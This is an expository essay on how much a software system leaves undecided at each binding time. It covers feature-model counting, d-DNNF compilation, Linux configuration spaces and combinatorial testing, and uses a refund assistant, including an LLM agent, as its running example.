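# Measuring what a system leaves undecided at build time, and whether it predicts how hard the system is to assure

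## Decisions a system leaves open, and when they are settled

The builders of a software system settle some of its behavior before release and leave the rest for later. A parking-ticket machine leaves little open beyond which coins people insert and which buttons they press. A word processor leaves open its display language, its add-ons and the document. An assistant built on a language model (a program that learns to continue text from a very large body of writing) leaves most of what happens in a conversation to instructions and records that arrive after release. An open choice is anything that affects the system's behavior but has no fixed value at the time being considered. The fields of software verification, configurable-product testing and AI model evaluation each have ways to measure how much a system leaves open. Whether any of those measures predicts how much evidence people need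 before they can trust the system is less settled.

### Assurance and what it costs

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". On this definition, one can assure only a claim about a system, not the system as such. A claim is a true-or-false statement that puts limits on some attribute of the system under stated conditions. Verification engineers usually call such a statement a property. Evidence is the data that an argument for the claim relies on, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits.

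Suppose a shop wants software that handles refunds and never pays one above 100 dollars without approval. Version A of its refund assistant is a fixed rule. If the customer returns the item within 30 days and the refund is 100 dollars or less, the program pays; it sends every other case to a supervisor. An engineer can read the rule, find the comparison with 100, try refunds of 99.99, 100 and 100.01 dollars, and be nearly done checking the approval requirement.

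Assurance difficulty is the amount of testing, proof or analysis needed to support a stated claim at a stated level of confidence. It can be very large even for a system with few options if the required confidence is high. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the example of commercial aircraft, where critical failures may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If engineers run a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without one. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century.

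Aircraft do get certified, because engineers also have strong reasons to believe that the design contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, with such reasons, n hours without failure support a forecast of roughly 10n more. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start, and each year of service without failure would then support the forecast for the next. The aircraft is the same in both calculations, so the difficulty of assurance depends on the claim, the confidence level and what people understand about the mechanism, as well as on the system. Predicting that difficulty from a measure of openness is hard, because the measure covers only some of these factors.

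### Delayed design decisions

Open choices have been studied longest in work on software product lines, which are families of similar products that a company assembles from shared parts. *Variability Issues in Software Product Lines*, by Bosch, Florijn and colleagues, says that a variation point "represents a delayed design decision". The designer separates the stable behavior from the part that will differ, defines an interface between them, and builds a mechanism for selecting among the alternatives, called variants. Someone later binds the variation point by picking a variant, and the moment when this happens is called the binding time. A variation point is open while people can still add variants and closed once they cannot. Some bindings are permanent.

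*A Taxonomy of Variability Realization Techniques*, by Svahnberg, van Gurp and Bosch, uses an email program as an example. The vendor chooses the operating system when compiling the program, and the user chooses between two protocols for receiving mail while it is running. Engineers delay such decisions because reversing a design decision is expensive and because one flexible product can serve several markets. For example, car makers sell mechanically identical engines that differ only in the controller's software.

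CMCrossroads' *Variation Management in Software Product Lines* lists nine binding times, from the reuse of a source file through development, build, packaging and installation to start-up and run time. Five are enough for most purposes: source, build, installation, start-up and run time. A product can use several of them, with each stage passing a partly bound product to the next.

Version B of the refund assistant is a product of this kind. A vendor sells it to many shops with five yes/no options:

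- refund the shipping cost as well as the price
- accept returns for 60 days instead of 30
- pay in store credit instead of to the customer's card
- add a 10 percent bonus to store credit
- skip the inspection of returned goods for regular customers

The shop's manager sets all five at installation, and two of them directly affect whether the 100-dollar property holds. An item at 95 dollars with 8 dollars of shipping costs 103 dollars, so if the program checks the limit before it adds the shipping, the property fails whenever that option is on.

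Svahnberg and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that "the later the binding is done, the more costly it is". The costs they describe are those of building and running the product, not of assuring it. Developers have to manage every variant for longer, and a program that binds at run time has to include the mechanisms for doing so, which slow it somewhat. Those mechanisms presumably also add to what has to be checked, though they did not measure that.

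AI has recently added a binding time near the start of the sequence. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (Tërnava, 2026) examined ten C and C++ programs written entirely by a language model from people's descriptions of what they wanted. The ten had 45 command-line options in total, and six had none, while the long-established x264 has 184. Size does not explain the gap, since the standard word-counting utility wc has eight options in about 800 lines. Tërnava argues that the model resolves every decision at "generation time", when it produces the source, unless the developer asks for something else. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but it suggests that option counts can mislead, because these programs appear to leave almost nothing open even though in many cases no person made the decisions.

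### Binding times around a language model

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior also depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *From Language to Action* (2025) distinguishes by timing between prompts, which act while the model is running, and fine-tuning, a further round of training that changes the weights. A company that builds a product on a model normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's prompts in every conversation.

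Adding software around the model turns it into an agent. *DUCTILE* (2026) defines the term this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). A tool is a function, such as a database lookup, that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it. The result becomes part of the next input, and the loop repeats. *Phronix* (2026) describes memory as notes that the software reloads in later sessions, and uses "harness" for the component that controls which text the model receives at each step. A harness is also called a scaffold.

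Version C of the refund assistant is such an agent. Its system prompt states the refund policy in plain English, including the 100-dollar limit. Its tools look up orders, issue refunds and message a supervisor, and its memory holds notes on earlier dealings with each customer. This is an ordinary kind of agent, and by December 2026 Amazon Web Services had added refund processing to its own customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

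| Moment | What gets settled in the refund assistant | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The 30-day limit in version A | Developers |
| Build | The payment service that version B connects to | The vendor |
| Installation | Version B's five options | The shop's manager |
| Start-up | Version C's system prompt and list of tools | The shop's developers |
| Start of a conversation | The notes that version C's scaffold reloads from memory | Earlier conversations |
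| During a conversation | Messages and order records | Customers and the shop's database |
| Later training | New weights for version C's model | The model's developer |

Choices settled in the lower rows are less binding than those settled in the upper rows. Once the vendor has compiled version B for one payment service, version B uses that service. A system prompt offers no such guarantee. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites research in which models failed to follow system prompts consistently, particularly over long conversations and with complex instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A default is therefore an open choice with a starting value. But both kinds of rule describe the behavior OpenAI wants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet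 fully behave that way.

Later training also reopens decisions that seemed settled. Models can change without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, and the organization using them may be unable to anticipate what will be different. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that changes to prompts and interfaces can also alter behavior that developers had already accepted. Test results from before such a change may no longer apply.

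### Four things "undetermined" can mean

People call a system's behavior undetermined for at least four different reasons, and each one calls for different evidence.

A system may leave a choice for someone to make after it is built, as with version B's options and version C's system prompt. The vendor can list these choices, restrict them, or test the likely settings before a customer uses them.

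The behavior may instead depend on an input from the world, which no engineer selects. Sometimes the possible inputs form a simple range, as refund amounts do, but often they don't. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), a paper on automated driving, describes public roads as an open context, with infinitely many characteristics and interactions that nobody can list in full, some of which appear only after release. Customers' messages to version C are probably more like public roads than like refund amounts.

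A system can also leave a decision to chance. The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random from probabilities that the model computes, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats this as breaking conventional testing's assumption that the same input produces the same output. One passing run is enough to settle a test case for version A, but for version C it shows only that the system can pass, and the engineer needs repeated runs to estimate how often it does.

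Finally, a finished system can have behavior that nobody specified. Suppose a customer asks version C for two refunds of 60 dollars on a single 120-dollar item, and the system prompt doesn't mention split refunds. Version C will do something, even if the shop never decides what it should do. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, but do so inconsistently. The property can also leave out something people expect. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the intended purpose, which people have written down, from the aimed purpose, which they expect but don't state. Two 60-dollar refunds satisfy the 100-dollar property as written but very likely defeat its point.

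### Why openness might make assurance harder

The proposal under test is that the more a system leaves open, the harder it is to assure. The simplest argument for it is that each open choice multiplies the situations in which the property has to hold, and evidence from one situation may not apply to another.

Two works on AI suggest that systems which leave more open are harder to evaluate. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that the features that make an AI system general-purpose also make it much harder to assure as safe. Evaluators can calculate accuracy for a narrow task fixed in advance, but they have no settled standard of correctness for open-ended outputs. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the designer's choice between rules and judgment for Anthropic's models. Clear rules make behavior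 more predictable and violations easier to spot, while judgment copes better with new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They mostly prefer judgment, and see the best case for rules where errors would be severe or judgment might prove unreliable. These are reasoned positions from people close to the problem, but neither work measures how much evidence the more open system would need.

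*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) orders systems by how much of each is AI. At the low end are systems such as self-driving cars, which have plenty of conventional engineering around an AI component that handles perception. Engineers treat that component as an untrusted black box and use a separate component, called a guard, to check its output while it runs. Further along are systems that use AI for one specific purpose, such as logistics. Knowing the purpose lets engineers identify the possible harms and work out how much assurance they need.

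The next systems are mostly AI with a thin wrapper. Their builders tend to put the protections inside the model, through fine-tuning or prompts. Bloomfield and Rushby think such protections will inevitably be imperfect and want external checks instead, though the checker will often need AI of its own. A general language model with a prompt, and perhaps the ability to act, is at the far end. Its correct behavior is hard to define, let alone check. The hazards of a general tool also depend on its use, as they argue in their 2024 report, so its protections have to work wherever it is used. Version C has the parts of a system at this far end but the narrow purpose of one much nearer the middle.

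This ordering fits the proposal, but it does not separate openness from other factors. Along the continuum, the share of AI rises, the purpose broadens and the engineers understand less of the mechanism, all at the same time. Bloomfield and Rushby stress understanding most, since they hold that assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components work. They would still call a perception network with frozen weights, one task and no options an untrusted black box, even though it leaves nobody anything to choose.

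A system can leave much undecided and still be relatively easy to assure for a particular property. Suppose the shop places a guard, a short conventional program, between version C and the bank as the only route to the money, and the guard rejects any payment above 100 dollars that lacks a supervisor's approval. The system prompt, messages, memory and random draws then don't affect whether payments follow this rule. The engineer has to assure only the guard and the absence of any other route, which is not much more work than assuring version A. The guard doesn't help with a different property, such as the assistant never misstating the returns policy.

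### Four tests for a measure

Many of the candidate measures use bits. A bit is the amount of choice in one yes/no question, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ alternatives. The base-2 logarithm converts the number of alternatives to bits. For example, 32 alternatives correspond to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and doubling the number of alternatives adds one bit.

By this measure, version B leaves 5 bits open at installation if the vendor allows every combination of its options. In version C, the system prompt alone leaves about 16,600 bits open if it has 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, since each token contributes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits.

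A good measure should be well defined, so that two people who apply it to the same system get the same number. The figure for version C meets this standard only after someone fixes the prompt's length and the vocabulary, and decides whether gibberish and rewordings count as separate choices. People must also be able to compute the measure, or at least estimate it with a known error. That is easy for this figure, and much harder for any measure that depends on what the model does with the prompt. Finally, the measure should allow comparison between systems as different as a fixed rule and an agent. Measuring in bits allows this, but a plain count of options does not.

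The last test is whether a higher score predicts that a system will need more evidence to establish the same property with the same level of confidence. Version C scores 16,600 bits with or without the guard in front of the bank, but the work of assuring the 100-dollar property differs greatly between the two.

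## Counting the configurations a system allows

Version B's five yes/no options leave 5 bits open only if the vendor allows all 32 combinations. Vendors seldom do, because some options require others and some conflict. A better count includes only the combinations the vendor permits. To get it, engineers need a precise record of the rules and a program that counts the combinations those rules allow.

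### From options to a formula

Engineers usually keep that record in a feature model, which is a list of options, called features, and the constraints that link them. Sundermann, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting d-DNNFs for Repetitive Counting Queries on Feature Models*, call a configuration valid if it turns every option on or off and satisfies every constraint. Their example is a simplified PC that needs exactly one operating system (Linux, Windows or Mac) and at least one file system (FAT32, NTFS or APFS). NTFS requires Windows, and APFS requires Mac. Seven configurations satisfy these rules: one with Linux, three with Windows and three with Mac.

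Version B's options are refunding the shipping (a), 60-day returns (b), store credit (c), the bonus on store credit (d) and skipping the inspection (e).

Suppose the vendor has two rules. A shop that pays in store credit must also refund the shipping, so c requires a. Every shop must also offer either the shipping refund or the longer return period, so at least one of a and b is on. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the two rules make one formula:

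F = (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬c ∨ a)

The second bracket expresses "c requires a" as "c is off or a is on". Every assignment of on and off that makes F true is a valid configuration, so counting configurations means counting F's satisfying assignments.

This one is small enough to count by hand. If a is on, both rules hold whatever b and c are, which gives four settings. If a is off, b has to be on and c has to be off, which gives one more. Neither rule involves d or e, so each of them doubles the total, giving 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. Version B therefore leaves log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits, open.

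Constraints often remove far more than that. The feature model of JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, has 45 variables but only a little over 26,000 valid configurations, according to *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025). Its constraints therefore reduce what is left undecided from 45 bits to about 14.7.

### How a model counter works

A SAT solver is a program that looks for a single assignment that satisfies a formula. This is fast on feature models. In *A Fast Counting-Free Algorithm for Computing Atomic Sets in Feature Models*, Heß (2025) reports that it takes a few milliseconds after initial setup, even for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). Counting all satisfying assignments is much harder, and listing them one by one is infeasible for a large model.

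A model counter computes the number of allowed configurations without listing them, much like the hand calculation above. It picks an option, counts the assignments with that option on, counts those with it off, and adds the two. When the remaining formula splits into parts that have no options in common, it counts each part separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the count for each part so it can reuse it if the same part appears again.

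Sundermann and colleagues identified 21 uses for counts of valid configurations, and 14 of these uses need many counts of the same feature model. For example, an engineer might want to know how many configurations an error could affect. In the PC example, an error in FAT32 affects five of the seven configurations and an error in NTFS affects only two, so the FAT32 error may be the one to fix first. Counting the affected configurations for each option in a model with thousands of options can take days if the counter starts from scratch each time.

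Their solution is to compile the formula once into a form that makes counting easy, called a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form). Existing compilers build it from the trace of a single model-counting run. One d-DNNF for version B is:

[(a ∧ (b ∨ ¬b) ∧ (c ∨ ¬c)) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ ¬c)] ∧ (d ∨ ¬d) ∧ (e ∨ ¬e)

It is longer than F but has the same satisfying assignments, and three properties make it easy to count:

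- Parts joined by "and" never share an option, so their counts multiply. (This is the "decomposable" in the name.)
- Alternatives joined by "or" can never both be true, so their counts add with no double counting. (This is "deterministic".)
- Alternatives joined by "or" always mention the same options, so the sum leaves nothing out. The pieces such as (b ∨ ¬b), which are always true, are there for this reason.

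Counting starts by giving each option or negated option the value 1 and works outward. The alternative with a on comes to 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, and the one with a off comes to 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. They add up to 5, and d and e bring the total to 20. Counting only the configurations with a on and e off means giving ¬a and e the value 0 and repeating the arithmetic, which gives (4 + 0) × 2 × 1 = 8. This doesn't require solving the formula again, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the d-DNNF.

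Sundermann and colleagues tested this on 62 industrial feature models. Reusing a d-DNNF was up to 8,300 times faster than calling a model counter for every question, and it cut some analyses from days to minutes. The compiler still has to finish once, which is about as hard as the first count.

### Bits left open at each binding time

Counts of partial configurations make it possible to measure how much each binding time settles. Suppose the vendor builds a copy of version B with a on and e off. Eight configurations remain for the shop's manager, or 3 bits, so the build settled 4.32 − 3 = 1.32 bits. In general, the number of bits left open after binding time t is

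B(t) = log₂ #(F ∧ Pₜ)

where Pₜ is the list of decisions that people have made up to and including t, and # is the number of satisfying assignments. The amount that one stage settles is the drop in B from the stage before. If later stages only fix options and never add any, B cannot rise, and the drops add up to the whole. For this copy of version B, the build settles 1.32 bits and the installation settles the other 3.

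| Decision | Valid configurations left | Bits left open | Bits settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4.32 | 0 |
| a on | 16 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| a off | 4 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
| e off | 10 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| a on and e off | 8 | 3.00 | 1.32 |

Setting a yes/no option can settle more or less than one bit. Turning option a on settles only 0.32 bits, because most valid configurations have it on. Turning it off settles 2.32 bits, because b must then be on and c off. The amount also depends on the order in which options are set, since b settles nothing once a is off.

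The formula assumes F stays the same. If customers can write new add-ons after release, as they can for many word processors, F keeps growing and B can go back up.

Even small programs can leave a fair amount undecided. In *Small Yet Configurable*, Tërnava and Lesoil (2026) examined 108 GNU coreutils programs, which are basic commands for tasks such as listing files and making directories. The programs had up to 76 options each, with an average configuration space of 2¹⁵, or 15 bits. This figure is rough because the researchers ignored constraints between options, which inflates it, and counted an option that takes any text, such as a file suffix, as a single option, which lowers it. They also followed the 20 least configurable programs over 85 releases and found that variability tended to grow, mainly through options set at compile time, which people who install a precompiled copy cannot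 set.

At the other extreme, Tërnava and Lesoil define a null-variable program as one with no configurability beyond its mandatory features. It has one valid configuration, so B is log₂ 1 = 0. Version A of the refund assistant is such a program. B covers only options, so a program that scores 0 might still accept any file or message as input.

The ten AI-generated programs that Tërnava studied came close to 0, because the language model had fixed nearly every choice when it generated them. Tërnava proposes doing this on purpose. The developer writes a specification for a family of programs, and the model generates a separate program for each variant. In a demonstration with the word-counting utility wc, Claude Opus 4 wrote three variants from a specification with six features. Line counting is always on in one variant and a command-line option in another, so the same choice has a different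 binding time in each.

When the model settles every option at generation time, each resulting program scores 0 bits, but the family may still be hard to assure. Tërnava acknowledges that two variants with the same feature may implement it differently, and that fixing a bug in one does not fix it in the others. A single configurable program would have shared code to test, whereas an engineer with three separately generated programs probably has to test each one. Settling the options at generation time therefore reduces the bits left open in each program but may increase the work of assuring the family.

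### Linux and the limits of exact counting

Linux is the usual test of how large a system these methods can handle. *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale* (Borges, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel with more than 15,000 interdependent options. Its dataset, TuxKConfig, contains 243,232 randomly generated configurations from seven versions of the kernel, released between 2017 and 2020. Building the 92,471 configurations of version 4.13 alone took more than 15,000 hours of processing. Yet just 18 independent yes/no options would allow more combinations than the dataset contains. Tërnava and Lesoil say the kernel has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms. At the common estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms, that would mean more than 265 bits.

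A valid configuration also isn't guaranteed to compile, let alone work. In *What percentage of valid configuration options successfully build?* (2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, a reader recalls generating random kernel configurations for a few days and finding a few that failed to build. This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates that a feature model describes the configurations its writers meant to allow, which may include some that don't build.

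Thüm (2020), in *A BDD for Linux?*, challenged researchers to find the exact number of valid Linux configurations. Kuiter, Sundermann and colleagues (2024), in *How Configurable is Linux?*, searched the literature and found no reported figure for any version. Even published counts of the options ranged from 5,913 to 62,482 for version 2.6.33 on x86 processors. Part of the difficulty is that people may be looking at different feature models, because the options vary with the source tree, the version and the type of processor. Until people agree on those, the measure fails the first test, that two people should get the same number.

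Heß tried to compile 14 well-known feature models, allowing ten minutes for each on one thread of an ordinary consumer processor. Ten of them finished, and their valid configurations can be counted exactly. The six models with the most variables were these:

| Feature model | Variables | Time to compile into a d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|
| A car maker's product line (automotive02) | 18,616 | 4 seconds |
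| Embtoolkit, for embedded systems (larger version) | 23,516 | 67 seconds |
| Linux 2.6.33.3 | 6,467 | Not finished |
| Buildroot, for embedded Linux systems | 14,910 | Not finished |
| Freetz, for router firmware | 31,012 | Not finished |
| Linux 6.4 | 47,122 | Not finished |

Failing to finish within ten minutes doesn't show that the last four models can't be counted. The car maker's model has almost three times as many variables as the older Linux model but took four seconds to count. Heß notes that it consists mostly of groups from which the customer picks exactly one option, and this simple structure may make it easy to count. The number of options is therefore a poor guide even to how hard the configurations are to count.

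Faster solvers haven't kept pace with Linux. Kuiter, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Can SAT Solvers Keep Up With the Linux Kernel's Feature Model?*, ran solvers from different years on kernel models from different years. Even with the best solver available at each point, performance fell by about 10 percent a year, or by half every seven years. The tests only required finding single satisfying assignments, which is much easier than counting them all.

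### Options that don't matter, and options that matter a lot

Counting configurations corrects some faults in a plain count of options. In *Reasoning About Variability Models Through Network Analysis*, Sanchez, Olivero and colleagues (2026) found that 19.84 percent of the features in a model of Linux 2.6.9 appear in no valid configuration and another 5.65 percent appear in all of them. About a quarter of the features therefore add nothing to the number of configurations. Heß merged each group of options that always change together into a single variable, which cut the larger Embtoolkit model from 23,516 variables to 1,750 without changing the number of valid configurations.

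But the formula contains only the rules for combining options, not what the options do. In version B, the bonus on store credit (d) has no effect unless the shop pays in store credit (c). Twelve of the 20 valid configurations have c off, and they form six pairs that differ only in d and behave identically. That leaves 14 different behaviors, or 3.81 bits. If the vendor adds a rule that d requires c, the count drops from 20 to 14, although the program does not change. One careful engineer could easily include that rule in the model and another leave it out.

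The gap is wider for a specific property. Only three cases matter to the 100-dollar property: the shop refunds the price alone, the price with shipping, or the price with shipping and a bonus. Options b and e affect which returns qualify but not how much the program pays, so an engineer who understands this has three cases to examine instead of 20.

Suppose the program has the fault described earlier and checks the limit before it adds the shipping. The property then fails in the 16 configurations with a on and holds in the other four. If the vendor builds the copy with a on and e off, the bits left open fall from 4.32 to 3, but the share of remaining configurations that break the property rises from 80 percent to 100 percent. Moving the check to the end, after all the additions, makes the property hold in all 20 configurations. An engineer who can show that every payment passes through that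 check has verified all the variants together, and the effort this takes hardly depends on the number of configurations.

Bits are also a poor measure of an option's importance. Turning e off settles about three times as many bits as turning a on, although e has no bearing on the 100-dollar limit. In the Linux 2.6.9 model, Sanchez and colleagues found one feature that 1,432 others require, directly or indirectly, while most of the rest are required by only a few. Options' effects on the finished software also vary widely. In TuxKConfig, kernels built from version 4.13 range from 7 to 1,698 megabytes, and Borges and colleagues suggest that particular options can greatly increase the size. A configuration that differs in one of those options counts the same as one that differs in a trivial setting.

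### Numbers and free text

The options so far have been yes/no choices, but many real options take a number or text. Suppose version B let the manager enter the return period as any whole number of days from 1 to 365. That option would account for log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, almost twice as many as the five yes/no options together. With no upper limit, the count would be infinite. Yet the engineer would still have only one comparison to check, between the customer's date and the shop's limit.

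Researchers must decide how to handle such options before they can count configurations, and their choice affects the result. Borges and colleagues dropped the 300 to 320 numeric and text options in each kernel version, arguing that these seldom matter much. Many other kernel options have three values: built into the kernel, left out, or compiled as a module that the kernel can load later. The researchers merged the last two, which cuts an unconstrained option from log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to 1 bit. Merging them is reasonable for predicting the size of the kernel file, their main use for the data, but it would be a mistake in a claim about which code can ever run, because someone can load a module after start-up.

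Better tools help with some kinds of rule. *Pseudo-Boolean d-DNNF Compilation for Expressive Feature Modeling Constructs* (Sundermann, Vill and colleagues, 2025) extends compilation to constraints such as "between two and four of these ten options", which translate badly into the usual formulas. If an option accepts any text, someone still has to decide which texts count as different choices.

The same problem arises with language models. In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) built a feature model of the text-generation settings in Hugging Face Transformers, an open-source library for running models. The feature model has 96 features and about 9.37 × 10¹² valid configurations, or 43.1 bits. One setting, temperature, controls how strongly the random draw favors the most likely tokens. The researchers replaced its continuous range with a short list of values, including 0.7, and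 treated each value as a yes/no feature. They based their choices on earlier studies and the library's documentation, but a list twice as long could add as much as one bit without any change to the library.

Zine and colleagues could not run trillions of configurations, so they measured energy use, speed and accuracy on small samples, some chosen to cover pairs of settings. This served their purpose of finding efficient settings for programming tasks. For assuring version C, however, the 43.1 bits omit the largest open choice, the system prompt, which alone leaves about 16,600 bits open. The prompt adds nothing to the researchers' total because they took their prompts unchanged from a standard set of programming problems.

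## Testing combinations of options instead of every configuration

Testers of configurable software have relied for decades on small samples like those of Zine and colleagues. They assume that most failures depend on only a few options, so a set of tests that includes every small combination of settings at least once should find nearly all of them. If they are right, a system with a huge number of configurations may need only a few dozen tests.

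### Covering arrays

Suppose a device has three on/off switches and therefore eight settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show that four tests cover every pair of switch positions:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
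| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Each row of the table is a test and each column is an option. Any two columns contain off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. Testers call such a table a covering array. An array has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t options appears in at least one test, so this one has 2-way, or pairwise, coverage. It lacks 3-way coverage because, for example, no test turns on all three switches. These tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

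The method saves work because one test covers many pairs of options at once. Ten yes/no options have 1,024 configurations but only 45 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, making 180 in all, and each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. Four tests would be enough if they never overlapped, but some overlap is unavoidable. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum as six.

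Their reasoning also explains why the number grows so slowly. With six tests, each option is a column of six ons and offs. If every column has three of each, any two columns contain all four combinations unless they are identical or exact opposites. There are 20 such columns, which form ten pairs of opposites, and taking one column from each pair gives ten options. In general, the largest number of yes/no options whose pairs N tests can cover is

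C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Each extra test roughly doubles this number. Seventeen tests are enough for 11,440 options and 18 are enough for 24,310. So 15,000 options, about as many as the Linux kernel has, would need 18 tests if there were no constraints between them. In other words, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

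Increasing t requires many more tests. For n options with v values each, the number of tests is proportional to vᵗ log n, so raising t by one multiplies the number by roughly v. Covering every triple of ten yes/no options takes 13 tests, compared with six for every pair. Covering every triple of 34 yes/no options takes only 33 tests, though the options have 17 billion configurations. Options with many values need far more tests. One tool can cover all pairs of 20 options with ten values each in 180 tests, but Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimated that covering every combination of four would take about 20,000.

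### What constraints change

Constraints between options can push the number of tests in either direction. Without any rules, version B's five options need six tests, because five tests can cover the pairs of only four options. The vendor's two rules (store credit requires the shipping refund, and every shop offers either the shipping refund or longer returns) forbid two of the 40 pair combinations. Five tests cover the other 38:

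| Test | Shipping refund (a) | 60-day returns (b) | Store credit (c) | Bonus (d) | No inspection (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | off | off | on |
| 4 | on | off | on | on | off |
| 5 | on | on | on | off | on |

Other constraints increase the number of tests. Fifty yes/no options with no constraints need nine tests to cover all pairs. If the customer must pick exactly one of the 50, no test can turn on two of them, so turning each one on once takes 50 tests. Under this constraint, the number of tests grows at least linearly with the number of options instead of logarithmically.

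Constraints also make the smallest array harder to find. Without them, the formula gives its size. Once a rule forbids some pairs, the problem becomes NP-hard, as Serra and colleagues note, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Most testers therefore use tools that produce a reasonably small array, which may not be the smallest.

### How many factors a failure needs

Pairwise testing was already popular when NIST researchers began to ask, in 1999, how many factors it takes to trigger a real failure. A factor can be an option or an input value. In their 2004 study, Kuhn and colleagues went through 329 error reports from a large data-management system that NASA was developing, and compared them with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. Later studies added network security software and a module for avoiding aircraft collisions.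 The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives the cumulative percentage of failures that each number of factors could trigger:

| Factors | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
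| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure in the six systems needed more than six factors, and NIST's *Our Research Program* reports the same limit for thousands of failure reports. But pairwise testing could miss almost a third of the server failures and nearly half of the faults in the collision-avoidance module. The module's results are weaker evidence than the rest because researchers planted the faults, as NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* points out.

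Failures may depend on only a few factors because programs rarely test many variables at once. The 2010 guide reports on 7,685 conditional statements in aircraft software. About 74 percent tested a single variable and 94 percent tested at most two, although one tested 19.

These figures are uncertain, partly because only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls had enough detail to count the factors. More importantly, the naturally occurring failures include only those that somebody noticed, reported and explained, and a failure that depends on eight factors is less likely to be among them. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) found signs that complex bugs, which are usually hard to reproduce, involve more interacting factors than simple ones.

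*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that covering combinations helps to find faults. It compared 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and concluded that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well the set detects faults.

### Testing every variant of JHipster

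Testing every configuration avoids the reporting bias, because it catches rare failures along with common ones. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues did this for JHipster, a web-application generator, in *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017). They left out some variants, such as those using the proprietary Oracle database, and built and tested the remaining 26,256. This took 4,376 hours of processor time, spread over 80 machines and four nights. Preparing the test infrastructure had already taken eight person-months.

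Of these variants, 9,376 (35.7 percent) failed to compile or build. The researchers traced all but 242 of the failures to six faults and blamed the rest on the test environment. Five involved two options each. The most damaging was a missing dependency that broke all 3,519 variants combining the MariaDB database with the build tool Gradle. Another was a missing import that broke the 128 variants combining the MongoDB database with social-network login. The sixth fault broke 1,468 variants and occurred only when four options were combined: MariaDB, Docker packaging, an application not split into separate services, and no search engine.

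Because they knew all six faults, Halin and colleagues could measure how many of them a smaller sample would have found:

| How the sample was chosen | Variants tested | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| JHipster team's own selection | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 12 | 2.7 on average |
| 2-way coverage | 41 | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 4.5 on average |
| 3-way coverage | 126 | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 5.3 on average |
| 4-way coverage | 374 | 6 |
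| Every variant | 26,256 | 6 |

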